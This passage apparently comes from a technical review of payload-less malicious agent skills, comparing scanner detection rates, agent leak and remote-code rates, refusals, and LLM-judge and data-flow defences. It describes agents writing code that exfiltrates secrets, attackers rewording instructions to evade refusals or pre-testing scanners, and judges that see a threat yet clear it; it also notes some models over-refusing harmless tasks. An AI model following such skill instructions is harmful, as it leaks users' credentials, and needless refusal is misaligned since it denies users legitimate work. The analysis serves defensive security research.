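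Wang and colleagues' test is the closest to scanning a package that has no payload. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, caught none of the malicious skills. Another tool, SkillFortify, caught 25.3% of them but also flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. These figures probably understate how well rules can detect malicious prose, because the test left out scripts that may have contained the harmful parts of some skills.

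OASB, one of the datasets Yang and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it expresses malicious behaviour mainly in natural language. The static rules in Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of OASB's 93 malicious skills, and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites higher rates of 21% to 35% for static scanners on the prompt-injection and agent-control attacks in MalSkillBench. Guo and colleagues based their prompt injections on published collections, so some may contain phrases the rules already cover.

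Natural-language instructions explain only some of the failures. Yang and colleagues traced 1,935 misses by four rule-based scanners, counting a skill once for each scanner that missed it. In 1,120 cases, the scanner had no rule that matched the malicious behaviour. In 482, the skill gave its harmful instructions in natural language, and in 310 the scanner detected the behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill. Even some of the natural-language skills relied on existing malware, which they told the agent or user to download. Better rules could reduce the first group of misses, though the researchers warn that broader rules would also raise more false alarms.

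Attackers can also test a skill against a public scanner before publishing it. Trail of Bits got four malicious skills past the scanners at ClawHub, skills.sh and Cisco, and needed less than an hour to devise and build three of them. The four skills used several kinds of attack, so the test reveals little about payload-less attacks in particular, but it shows why a marketplace's "no issues found" label is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

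### The 0% detection rate

In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu and colleagues used SkillScan and LLM Guard to compare their payload-less skills with two attacks that include code. LLM Guard is an open-source collection of classifiers that check text for source code, passwords, known ways of manipulating a model and other warning signs. A skill counted as detected if SkillScan issued a warning or the skill failed any LLM Guard check.

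| Where the attacker put the harmful code | Detected by SkillScan | Detected by LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate script | 62.00% | 96.00% |
| In a snippet in the documentation | 91.61% | 99.81% |
| Nowhere in the package | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The results differ because both tools had detected only the code snippets, so they had nothing left to detect once the snippets were removed. According to the logs, SkillScan had matched the names of functions that read settings and send web requests, and LLM Guard's classifiers for code and passwords had flagged the same snippets.

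LLM Guard's 99.81% is less impressive than it looks because the comparison includes no false-positive rates, and a check that reacts to code will also react to the code examples in harmless skills. In Guo and colleagues' test, LLM Guard flagged 1,215 of 4,000 harmless skills and caught only 44.6% of the malicious ones.

Liu and colleagues wrote 12 payload-less skills and combined each with 50 user tasks, which gave 600 test cases. However, a scanner inspects a skill before the user has asked for anything, so changing the task doesn't create a new test of the scanner. Counted by skill, the result is 0 detections out of 12.

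Suppose the scanner's true detection rate for such skills is p. The probability that it misses all 12 is (1 − p)¹². This probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The result is therefore compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 22% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). Treating all 600 cases as independent would lower the bound to about 0.5%, but would count each skill 50 times.

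Even the 22% figure wrongly assumes that the 12 skills are a random sample of payload-less attacks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it scored below the scanner's threshold. Less careful attackers might leave more traces. In a later experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote failed skills, and some of its versions put code-like text back into the prose. LLM Guard flagged up to 33.33% of those versions. The researchers discarded them, and neither tool detected the final versions.

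The choice of scanners also limits what the result shows. LLM Guard's classifiers detect particular kinds of text, and none of them predicts what an agent would do with a set of instructions. The full version of SkillScan in *Agent Skills in the Wild* also uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the whole skill, but only if the static rules or LLM Guard have already flagged it. Both missed all 12, so the model would never have received them. This is a flaw in the order of the stages, and the result doesn't show whether the model would have detected the attack.

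Liu and colleagues suggest using a separate language model to check a skill's intent before installation, but they did not test one. They also did not try a frontier model as an LLM judge. Their result is good evidence that tools which match code and familiar phrases will miss a carefully written payload-less skill, but not that every scanner will.

### What follows from the missing code

A scanner cannot match code that nobody has written yet, and perfect malware detection is impossible. Neither fact implies that the text of the package contains no evidence of an attack, although discussions of payload-less attacks tend to merge the three claims.

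Unwritten code has no hash, syntax tree or data flow for a scanner to check, so adding more rules for code will not help. A scanner could ask a model to write the script that the instructions seem to call for, and then inspect the result. That might provide a useful warning, but the user's model could write something different. Scanning the package fails largely because it happens before the code exists. Once the agent has written its script, a framework could apply the same static analysis to it before running it.

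In 1987, the computer scientist Fred Cohen published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so such a detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call this kind of problem undecidable.

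A similar undecidability argument applies to all malware, including malware whose code is in the package, so undecidability cannot explain why SkillScan caught 91.61% of the skills with embedded snippets and none of the payload-less ones. It also doesn't rule out a detector that is right about nearly all the skills people actually publish, or one that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

The package's text must contain enough information for the agent's model to write the harmful code, so another reader may be able to work it out too. In one of Liu and colleagues' test runs, the model under attack recognised that the instructions amounted to downloading and running unknown code, explained why this was dangerous and refused. Both scanners had passed the same kind of prose. On OASB, adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised its detection rate from 7.5% to 96.8%, although those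 skills were not designed to evade a language model.

Vague wording makes a skill harder to judge, but it can also make the attack less reliable. In another test run, the model misinterpreted which data the skill was meant to collect and sent harmless details about the computer instead of its secrets.

A reviewer needs some facts that are not in the package. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious upload can have the same structure as a legitimate request to an outside service. A reviewer who understands every sentence of SKILL.md may therefore still have to find out who owns the destination address.

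## How often agents write and run the harmful code

Agents differ widely in how often they write and run the code that a payload-less skill calls for. Success rates in published tests of malicious skills range from zero for some kinds of harm to more than 95%, depending on the model, the framework and how the researchers defined success. In most of these tests, the skills already contained a payload. In two experiments, the agent had to write the harmful code itself, so these are the closest match to a payload-less attack.

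### The payload-less experiment

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how often agents carried out the 12 payload-less skills that SkillScan and LLM Guard had failed to detect. They paired each skill with 50 user tasks from established benchmarks of data analysis, programming and shell commands. They ran all 600 combinations in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, testing each agent with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and the open-weight models GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7. Each run used an isolated container and a test server in place of the attacker's.

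The researchers used some of the skills to try to steal secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. They used the others to attempt remote code execution, where the victim's machine downloads and runs an attacker's code. They counted a theft only if the test server received the exact secrets they had targeted, and recorded a partial leak if the agent ran an upload but sent harmless or incomplete data. They counted remote code execution only if monitoring confirmed that the downloaded code had loaded and run without crashing. They did not count suspicious scripts that an agent wrote but never ran.

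| Framework | Model | Full leak | Partial leak | Remote code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 65.00% | 30.00% | 39.67% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5 | 56.67% | 35.67% | 52.30% |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.00% | 52.67% | 67.33% |
| OpenClaw | Average | 49.89% | 39.45% | 53.10% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.4 mini | 43.67% | 11.00% | 5.33% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5 | 37.67% | 17.33% | 2.67% |
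| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.00% | 44.33% | 64.33% |
| Claude Code | Average | 41.11% | 24.22% | 24.11% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.67% | 18.67% | 46.67% |
| Codex | GLM-5 | 63.00% | 20.00% | 22.67% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.00% | 48.67% | 61.67% |
| Codex | Average | 59.56% | 29.11% | 43.67% |

Both attacks sometimes worked in all nine combinations. The highest rate of full leaks was 77.67%, with GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, and the highest rate of remote code execution was 67.33%, with MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenClaw. In the remote-code cases, the agent wrote only a short loader, which downloaded the rest of the code from the server. A defender could still detect that download, so the leak figures better measure an attack that uses no ready-made code.

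Claude Code had the lowest averages, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the framework's restrictions on what programs can do. But its average for remote code execution combines a rate of 64.33% for MiniMax-M2.7 with rates near zero for the other two models. The same restrictions applied to MiniMax-M2.7, so the other two models must have behaved differently, perhaps by refusing more often or by writing code that the framework blocked.

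The percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. They are consistent with 300 cases for each type of attack, probably six skills with 50 tasks each. If so, a single skill could change a result by almost 17 percentage points. That could explain the gap between GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5 in OpenClaw, but not the gap between 5.33% and 64.33% in Claude Code.

Liu and colleagues also assumed that the user had already installed the skill and that the agent had loaded it. Their containers had no company firewall or security software that might have stopped the generated code. They tested none of Anthropic's models, even in Claude Code, so the Claude Code rows are weak evidence of what happens when it runs a Claude model.

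Revising a malicious skill sometimes made a failed attack succeed. The researchers had a model revise the skills from 60 remote-code cases that had failed in Claude Code. The best round of revisions succeeded in 19 of the 60 cases with GLM-5 and 11 with GPT-5.4 mini, while the worst succeeded in 3 and 1. Testing an agent against one version of a malicious skill therefore reveals little about how the agent would handle the next version.

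### Whether better-aligned models are more vulnerable

Liu and colleagues argue from these results that better-aligned models, meaning those better trained to follow instructions and behave as their developers intend, are more vulnerable. They say such models follow complicated rules more faithfully and are better at turning a vague description into the exact command it implies. They call this the "Alignment-Security Paradox". Their evidence is that GPT-5.4 mini, which they regard as especially well aligned, had the highest average rate of full leaks.

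The partial leaks weaken this argument. Adding them to the full leaks gives the share of cases in which the agent wrote and ran any upload.

| Model | Full leak | Partial leak | Any upload | Remote code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.1% | 19.9% | 82.0% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 52.5% | 24.3% | 76.8% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.0% | 48.6% | 84.6% | 64.4% |

MiniMax-M2.7 ran an upload slightly more often than GPT-5.4 mini, but it sent the wrong data more often. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how often they worked out what to send, and much less in how willing they were to send something. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may have caused some of the partial leaks by stopping a model from collecting real secrets, but they do not report how many.

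The models rank differently for remote code execution. Attacks succeeded more than twice as often against MiniMax-M2.7 as against GPT-5.4 mini, which would have been the most vulnerable model if the paradox were a general rule.

The researchers also had no measure of alignment. They compared three models from three developers, which differ in many other ways, and judged GPT-5.4 mini to be well aligned by its reputation. The results do support the narrower claim that a model that understands instructions better can carry out a malicious one more accurately if it doesn't refuse. Training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse harmful ones both count as alignment, but here the first can make an attack more likely to succeed and the second can make it less likely.

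### When the agent rewrites harmless code

The other experiment, reported in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the narrower point. It used skills that came with harmless Python scripts, and the skills' written instructions led the agent to change a script so that it did harm. The experiment covered 12 kinds of harm, with 300 skills for the open-weight models and 50 for the commercial ones.

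They decided whether an attack had worked by running the altered script again in a sandbox and looking for a specific effect, such as a request arriving at a test server or a test file disappearing. Their rates therefore measure how often an agent wrote harmful code that worked, not how often that code did harm during the original task.

The average success rate was 18.7% for Qwen3-8B and 41.6% for the larger Qwen3.6-35B, which was more vulnerable to every kind of harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger model was better at following multi-step instructions. The two models also belong to different generations, so size may not be the only cause.

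Among the commercial models, GPT-5 averaged 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 19.0%. Sonnet is far more capable than Qwen3-8B but had almost the same average, so a more capable model is not necessarily more vulnerable. Qwen3-8B probably failed to carry out many of the instructions, whereas Sonnet seems to have selectively resisted them.

Sonnet never produced a working script that sent data to a remote server, uploaded local files or downloaded a program, but it wrote code that deleted local files in 46% of cases and code that slowed the program down in 82%. Deleting a file or adding a delay can look like routine programming, unlike stealing data over the network, which looks like an attack. Because the rates differ so much, the overall average is a poor guide for a user who mainly fears stolen credentials or lost files.

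### Refusals and lucky escapes

An attack can fail because the agent recognised it or because the agent never reached the malicious part of the skill. Both lower the success rate, but only recognition is a defence. AgentTrap's results separate the two. Most of its malicious skills contain a payload, but the distinction also applies to skills without one.

Zhuang and colleagues gave agents ordinary tasks with the same 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills they had used to test scanners. They ran several models twice, once with a minimal set of tools and once inside a full agent framework, and classified each run by examining the complete record of the agent's actions. They counted an attack as blocked only if the agent reached the malicious part and then explicitly refused, stopped or contained it. They used separate labels for runs in which the attack never started ("attack not triggered")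 or left no trace in the record ("no attack evidence"), so that a model would not get credit when an attack failed by chance. Inconclusive runs include those spoiled by technical faults.

| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Not triggered | No evidence | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 3 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
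| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 10 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 22 | 9 | 4 |

Sonnet appears to have recognised attacks equally well with minimal tools and in Claude Code, but it encountered more of them in Claude Code. About twice as many attacks succeeded there (33, against 17 with minimal tools). However, 42 of the runs with minimal tools ended without the attack coming into play, while none did in Claude Code. Among runs in which the attack either succeeded or met an explicit block, it succeeded in 17 of 47 with minimal tools (36%) and 33 of 89 in Claude Code (37%).

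Haiku blocked 3 attacks in Claude Code, where Sonnet blocked 56, so a well-defended framework does not make up for a model that rarely refuses. Haiku's increase from 27 successful attacks to 72 is harder to interpret, because more than half of its runs with minimal tools were inconclusive. Zhuang and colleagues also tested two models in OpenClaw but did not treat the results as reliable, because the combination was unstable. The OpenClaw rows add up to 100 outcomes for 91 tasks.

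In Claude Code, Sonnet completed the harmless tasks without refusing any, so its refusals of harmful tasks did not come from general caution. With minimal tools, it was overcautious on 5 of the 50 harmless tasks.

The researchers then gave Sonnet an imaginary solo developer's standing instructions and saved notes. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, which they present as evidence that a user's setup changes the agent's security. The evidence is weak because successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and differences this small could easily arise by chance between two runs of the same test.

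In a larger benchmark, too, agents look safer than they are because in some runs they never use the poisoned file. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and framework on 879 attacks built from 71 skills. The payloads came with the packages, so these attacks were not payload-less either. For each combination, the paper gives the attack success rate across all runs and across only those in which the agent used the poisoned file.

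Attacks that did their damage within one session succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Their success rate was 27.4% overall and 41.3% when Claude used the poisoned file. Claude explicitly refused in 37.8% of runs. The attacks had an overall success rate of 81.4% against GPT-5.5 in Codex, which refused in 4.6% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash refused in 0.6%.

Ning and colleagues also tested attacks in which the first session altered the skill's files and the harm occurred when a later session used them. These attacks succeeded in only 9.4% of Opus's runs overall, but in 41.5% of the runs where the agent used the poisoned file, which implies that Opus used the file in about a quarter of runs. Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of the single-session attacks but only 2.1% of the delayed ones. Delayed attacks are harder for the model to recognize because neither session shows the whole attack.

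Refusals were even rarer in tests of two other coding agents. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned 471 real shell commands into 2,826 malicious skills. The attacks succeeded in about 96% of runs with Google's Gemini CLI and in 72% to 74% with Qwen Code. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent overlooked the malicious step or mentioned it without committing to run it. The success rates are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the skills contained the harmful command and Yang and colleagues also counted as successes some runs in which the agent said it would run the command but did not.

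Some of these results may overstate the danger of payload-less attacks. Ning and colleagues found that agents often run a bundled script without reading it, so the harmful lines may never enter the model's context. In a payload-less attack, the model has to write those lines itself, which gives it another chance to detect the harm. Liu and colleagues' results show that models often fail to do so, but no study has compared the same attacks with and without a payload across a large set of skills and frontier models.

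### Warning the model and relying on refusal

Adding a warning about malicious skills to the system prompt is an easy way to encourage refusals. Chen and colleagues told Qwen3.6-35B not to modify skill files, hide actions from the user or accept a skill's claims to special authority. The attacks' average success rate fell from 41.6% to 21.4%. The effect varied widely by type of harm, with the rate falling from 65% to 21% for hijacking the processor but only from 37% to 32% for copying private data to another local folder.

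Ning and colleagues tested a similar warning, with less consistent results. It lowered the attack success rate for some agents, but the rate stayed above 70% for nearly all of them. The researchers had chosen attacks with high success rates for this test, so the 70% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, a warning that fails to stop most of the effective attacks cannot be the main defence.

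Refusal also depends on how the attacker phrases the instructions. *CARI* (2026) reports that three harmful actions that had succeeded in at most 13.3% of runs in Codex and Claude Code succeeded in 33% to 73% after the researchers reworded the instructions. A low success rate in a test may therefore reflect the testers' wording.

A cautious model can also be less useful. In Ning and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of the users' tasks with clean skills and 47.6% with poisoned ones, probably because it sometimes rejected useful parts of a skill along with the malicious part. Most of the other agents completed about as many tasks with poisoned skills as with clean ones. Their users would have had little reason to notice an attack, since about half of the successful single-session attacks occurred in runs that also completed the user's task.

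Losing some work to a refusal is usually better for a defender than losing credentials. The more serious weakness is that the model decides anew in each run whether to refuse, and nothing outside the model enforces a refusal. Refusals reduce the number of attacks that reach the other defences, but they cannot guarantee that any particular attack will fail.

### Newer models

Neither payload-less experiment included a model from the second half of 2026. Developers' own tests suggest that newer models resist planted instructions better, although these tests mostly cover indirect prompt injection.

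Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of this kind. These results are further evidence against a general rule that better-aligned models are more vulnerable, since Anthropic's models became both more resistant to attacks and more capable.

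Sonnet 4.6 did comparatively well in several of the skill tests. Anthropic reports that its successor, Sonnet 5, resists prompt injection better and refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably, but also refuses more harmless cybersecurity requests.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% across the three GPT-5.6 models. These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. They also can't be compared directly with the 20.0% above, which comes from a different benchmark that allowed the attacker 15 attempts.

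The same model can produce different results in different settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

A low rate of successful indirect prompt injection is weak evidence that an agent will resist a malicious skill, because the model is meant to follow instructions in a skill but not those in a web page or an email. On the injection benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 20.8% of cases. In Codex, 81.4% of Ning and colleagues' single-session skill attacks succeeded against the same model. The two tests used different attacks, so the skill format cannot explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only the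 injection result would badly underestimate the risk from skills.

### Estimating the exposure of a particular agent

The most useful evidence comes from a test of the model and framework in use. Without one, a consistent pattern can serve as a rough guide. Codex with OpenAI's models was more vulnerable than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in AgentTrap, Ning and colleagues' benchmark, and *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested poisoned files in code repositories. The pattern does not extend to models that none of these studies tested, or to every Claude model, as Haiku's 72 failures show.

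The risk also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks succeeded most often, and agents warned users least often, when the user had asked the agent to run tests. An agent used mainly to run tests may therefore face more risk than the same agent used to answer questions about code.

An installed skill also gets more than one chance. Chen and colleagues found that success became more likely as they ran the same malicious skill repeatedly. Suppose that a skill loads in a fraction *l* of sessions and that, once loaded, it succeeds with probability *r*. If sessions are independent, the probability of at least one successful attack in *n* sessions is

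P = 1 − (1 − *lr*)ⁿ

Suppose a malicious skill loads in one session in ten. At the 43.67% rate of full leaks that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 mini in Claude Code, the probability of at least one leak in 20 sessions is about 59%. At an attack success rate of 2%, it is about 4%. The real probabilities are probably somewhat lower, because a model that handles a skill safely once is likely to do so again. Even so, a success rate that looks tolerable for one session can become a substantial risk over a month of daily use.

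## Reviewing what the instructions would make an agent do

If a payload-less skill gives the agent's model enough information to write the harmful code, another model of similar ability should be able to predict that code before installation. AgentTrap provides direct evidence for this. Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini review skill packages, and it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious ones. When the same model worked as an agent in Codex with those 91 packages, it blocked 2 attacks and carried out 64. The model could evidently recognise most of these attacks, but it rarely did so in the middle of a user's task. Part of the gap may arise because the reviewer received every file, whereas an agent can run a script without opening it.

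### What a reader can foresee

A reviewer has only the skill's text and must guess which model will use it, what the user will request and which tools will be available. A cautious reviewer can assume a capable model with broad access and imagine several ordinary requests. This causes more false alarms, and the reviewer may still overlook an instruction that matters only for an unusual request.

Some of the content a reviewer needs to see may not exist at the time of the review. Li and colleagues describe a skill that depends on an outside software package. After the review, the package's author publishes a malicious version, and the next run installs it. The reviewer could only have objected that the skill accepts any future version.

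*Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that most scanners examine each skill alone, although an agent can use several in one task and pass content between them through shared files or the conversation. These scanners could also miss the risk when one skill saves a computer's settings to a shared file for a good reason and another uploads whatever is in that file.

Uploads are hard to judge even when the reviewer predicts them perfectly, because many legitimate skills also upload files or report how people use them. Yang and colleagues describe a spreadsheet-summarising skill whose last step sends the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. AgentTrap includes a transcription skill that sends a preview of the transcript to an address for usage statistics (telemetry). The reviewer has to decide whether the user would accept the particular transfer, which depends on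 the data, who owns the address and whether the skill's description mentions the transfer. A review that lists each predicted action, with its data and destination, is therefore more useful than one that gives only a verdict, because somebody can then look up the destination.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a package and decides whether it is malicious. Zhuang and colleagues gave their judge the package's instructions, scripts and configuration files, and asked it whether the package would cause unsafe behaviour during an ordinary task. They compared this judge with two earlier scanners that also use a language model.

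| Scanner | Malicious packages flagged (of 91) | Harmless packages flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap's judge | 80 | 2 |
| SkillScan with its language model | 50 | 4 |
| Scanner from the marketplace survey *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 44 | 3 |

The comparison gives AgentTrap's judge an advantage. Zhuang and colleagues wrote its prompt from attacks observed on OpenClaw and others that experts considered plausible. They also built most of the malicious packages, so the prompt may describe the same kinds of attack that the test contains. SkillScan's model is at a further disadvantage because it reads only the skills that earlier stages have flagged. Two false alarms among 50 harmless packages are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere between about 1% and 14%.

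Yang and colleagues' results are better evidence, because they tested tools that other people had made. The best overall was skill-vetter, which missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones when it ran on the model Qwen3.6. It is itself a skill, with instructions for a coding agent to check a package's source, read every file and judge whether the requested permissions fit the stated purpose. Yang and colleagues switched off web access and code execution while it ran. Cisco's scanner with the same model missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged more harmless ones (17.8%). None of the marketplaces in the study used skill-vetter.

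These figures depend heavily on which model the tool uses. On a set of real malicious skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a tool catches most malicious skills and most of its alarms are correct. A marketplace that names its scanner but not the scanner's model therefore tells users little about how well the scanner works.

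### When a judge sees the threat and clears it

Yang and colleagues read the tools' findings and saw that, in some cases, a language model judge had described the malicious behaviour correctly but then rated it too low to block the skill, or dismissed it as harmless or out of scope. Many false alarms occurred because the tool flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed the password for its work.

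*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* reports the same weakness in a different design. To save money, its detector first runs a very small language model over the whole skill and ranks the passages by attention, the weight the model gives each one as it processes the text. A larger model then judges only the highest-ranked passages. In the final laboratory test, the malicious passage was among the top ten in 95% of the malicious skills. Most of the remaining misses happened because the larger model read the malicious passage and classified it as safe.

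The same study scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. Human reviewers checked 359 of the flagged skills, confirmed 131 as malicious, and classed another 80 as offensive tools, such as software for attacking other people's systems. The paper reports a precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) of 83%, which must come from a different count, since 131 is only 36% of 359.

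How a tool combines its findings affects which mistakes it makes. In Cisco's scanner, the language model can add a finding or raise its severity but cannot remove one that the fixed rules produced. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a second model pass can discard findings from either the rules or the model. The fixed rules usually find nothing in a payload-less skill, so both tools rely on the model's rating of how serious the behaviour is. A defender can reduce that reliance by having a person review every predicted transfer of private data, whatever severity the model gives it.

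Better instructions also help. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address the mistakes they had found, then tested the new version on held-out skills and an additional dataset. Its average F1 score rose in eight of nine settings, by as much as 22.7 percentage points.

Some tools warn so often that their warnings carry little information. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that the tool advised against installing 45.8% of them. Users who see that advice on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore it.

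A language model judge can also reach different verdicts on the same skill. In *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviewed a cryptocurrency wallet skill twice. In one run, it flagged that transfers between agents needed no approval, but in the other it classed this kind of trading as intentional and missed the problem. One skill cannot show how common such reversals are, but running the judge several times and counting any alarm is an easy precaution. Repeated runs do not help against an attacker who addresses the judge directly, because the judge is also a language model reading untrusted text and can be manipulated by prompt injection.

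### Turning the instructions into a program

Another approach uses the language model only for translation and leaves the verdict to fixed rules. *From Instructions to Exploits* introduces the Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS), which converts a skill's prose into a short program and then follows the data through it. In the agenda skill, for example, the data is a summary of the computer's settings, which the skill instructs the agent to send to a test address.

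SCS begins by splitting SKILL.md into instruction steps at its headings, list items and code blocks. A language model then translates each step, using only a fixed list of 28 operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data to an address. Advice about layout produces no operations. The sentence about settings might become this:

```
a = read_file("settings")
b = extract(a, "summary")
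http_post("test address", b)
```

A parser rejects operations that are not on the list, wrong arguments and undefined variables, and sends the errors back to the model for correction. SCS also repairs lost connections between steps. If the model had written "summary" in the last line instead of the variable b, the program would no longer show that the data being sent came from the settings file. SCS compares such words with the earlier steps and replaces them with the matching variable.

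Next, SCS builds a graph whose nodes are the statements and whose edges show where data goes. If the package has scripts in Python, JavaScript or shell, SCS graphs those too and joins the two graphs where an instruction runs a script. The joint graph matters for skills like the presentation editor that Schmotz and colleagues altered, where the prose contains an instruction to make a backup and the script uploads the file. Neither half looks especially alarming alone. The agenda skill has no scripts, so its whole graph comes from prose. Ordinary data-flow analysis had no variables to follow in that SKILL.md, but the translation supplies them.

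SCS then gives every variable three labels. Trust records where the data came from, on four levels from fully trusted to external. Sensitivity has five levels: public, internal, system, sensitive and secret. Capability is the set of operations that helped produce the value, such as reading a file or decoding hidden text. When two values with labels (T₁, S₁, C₁) and (T₂, S₂, C₂) combine, the result has the labels

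(max(T₁, T₂), max(S₁, S₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

Higher trust numbers mean less trustworthy data, so the result has the trust number of its least trustworthy input and the sensitivity of its most sensitive one. SCS repeats the calculation until no label changes.

Finally, fixed rules look for dangerous combinations. One of them reports possible exfiltration when

S(b) ≥ sensitive, and the operation that receives b can use the network

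The first line of the program determines whether this rule catches the agenda skill. SCS labels a file's contents public by default and raises the label if it recognises the path as sensitive.

| Part of the program | If SCS recognises the settings file as sensitive | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| a, the contents of the file | Sensitive | Public |
| b, the summary | Sensitive, inherited from a | Public |
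| Sending b to the test address | The rule reports possible exfiltration | The rule stays silent |

Environment variables start with the label "internal", two levels below the rule's threshold. SCS can also raise that label when the instructions give a revealing name, but not when they refer vaguely to "the settings". If a defender treated all local data as sensitive by default, the rule would catch the agenda skill, but it would also flag many legitimate skills that upload a file because the user wants them to.

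SCS still relies on a language model's judgement when the instructions appear to override the agent's safety rules or its need for the user's confirmation. The model determines whether the text is an actual instruction to do so or only quotes or explains one.

### How well the translation works

The researchers tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills with five different language models. On average, it caught 95.2% of the malicious skills (its recall), with a precision of 80.2%. The table compares it with three other tools run on the same skills and models. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which is possible because half of the test skills were harmless.

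| Tool | Detection rate | Precision | False-positive rate | Accuracy, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95.2% | 80.2% | 24% | 83.3% to 88.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.3% | 82.0% | 18% | 69.7% to 88.5% |
| Cisco's scanner | 89.7% | 62.8% | 53% | 63.7% to 73.9% |
| SkillSpector | 88.2% | 63.3% | 51% | 57.7% to 73.9% |

SCS and AI-Infra-Guard were almost equally accurate with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model for both. AI-Infra-Guard is an agent that reads the package and judges it directly, so SCS's translation made little difference to overall accuracy when the model was good. But SCS lost less accuracy with a weaker model, and it used about 59,000 tokens per skill, compared with about 243,000 for AI-Infra-Guard.

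The translation was mostly reliable. Two annotators determined what a correct translation of 400 instruction steps from real skills had to contain, and the five models met every requirement for 92.5% to 94.5% of the steps. The steps came from a random sample of ordinary skills, so the test does not show how accurately the translator would handle instructions that an attacker made vague on purpose, which would be harder to translate.

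The researchers also ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills they had collected in April 2026. It flagged 2,473 (3.7%), and after test runs and manual review they confirmed 627 as malicious, so about three in four alarms were unconfirmed. On the benchmark, SCS had flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills. That rate may be higher because the benchmark's harmless skills included some of ClawHub's most-installed ones, which probably do more with files and networks than the average skill.

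Two publishers had produced 88% of the 627 confirmed skills, so the total is better evidence that SCS can find a few large campaigns than that it can recognise hundreds of different attacks. By 15 July, the researchers could still identify only 23 of the 627 in ClawHub's records, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious.

### Measuring risk instead of malice

Wen and colleagues' tool, Semia, also translates prose before analyzing it, but it looks for a different problem. It checks whether text from an outsider, such as an email the agent reads, could trigger a dangerous action without a person's approval. In its main scenario, the attacker cannot change the skill. A skill whose honest author forgot to require approval for payments therefore counts as a positive result.

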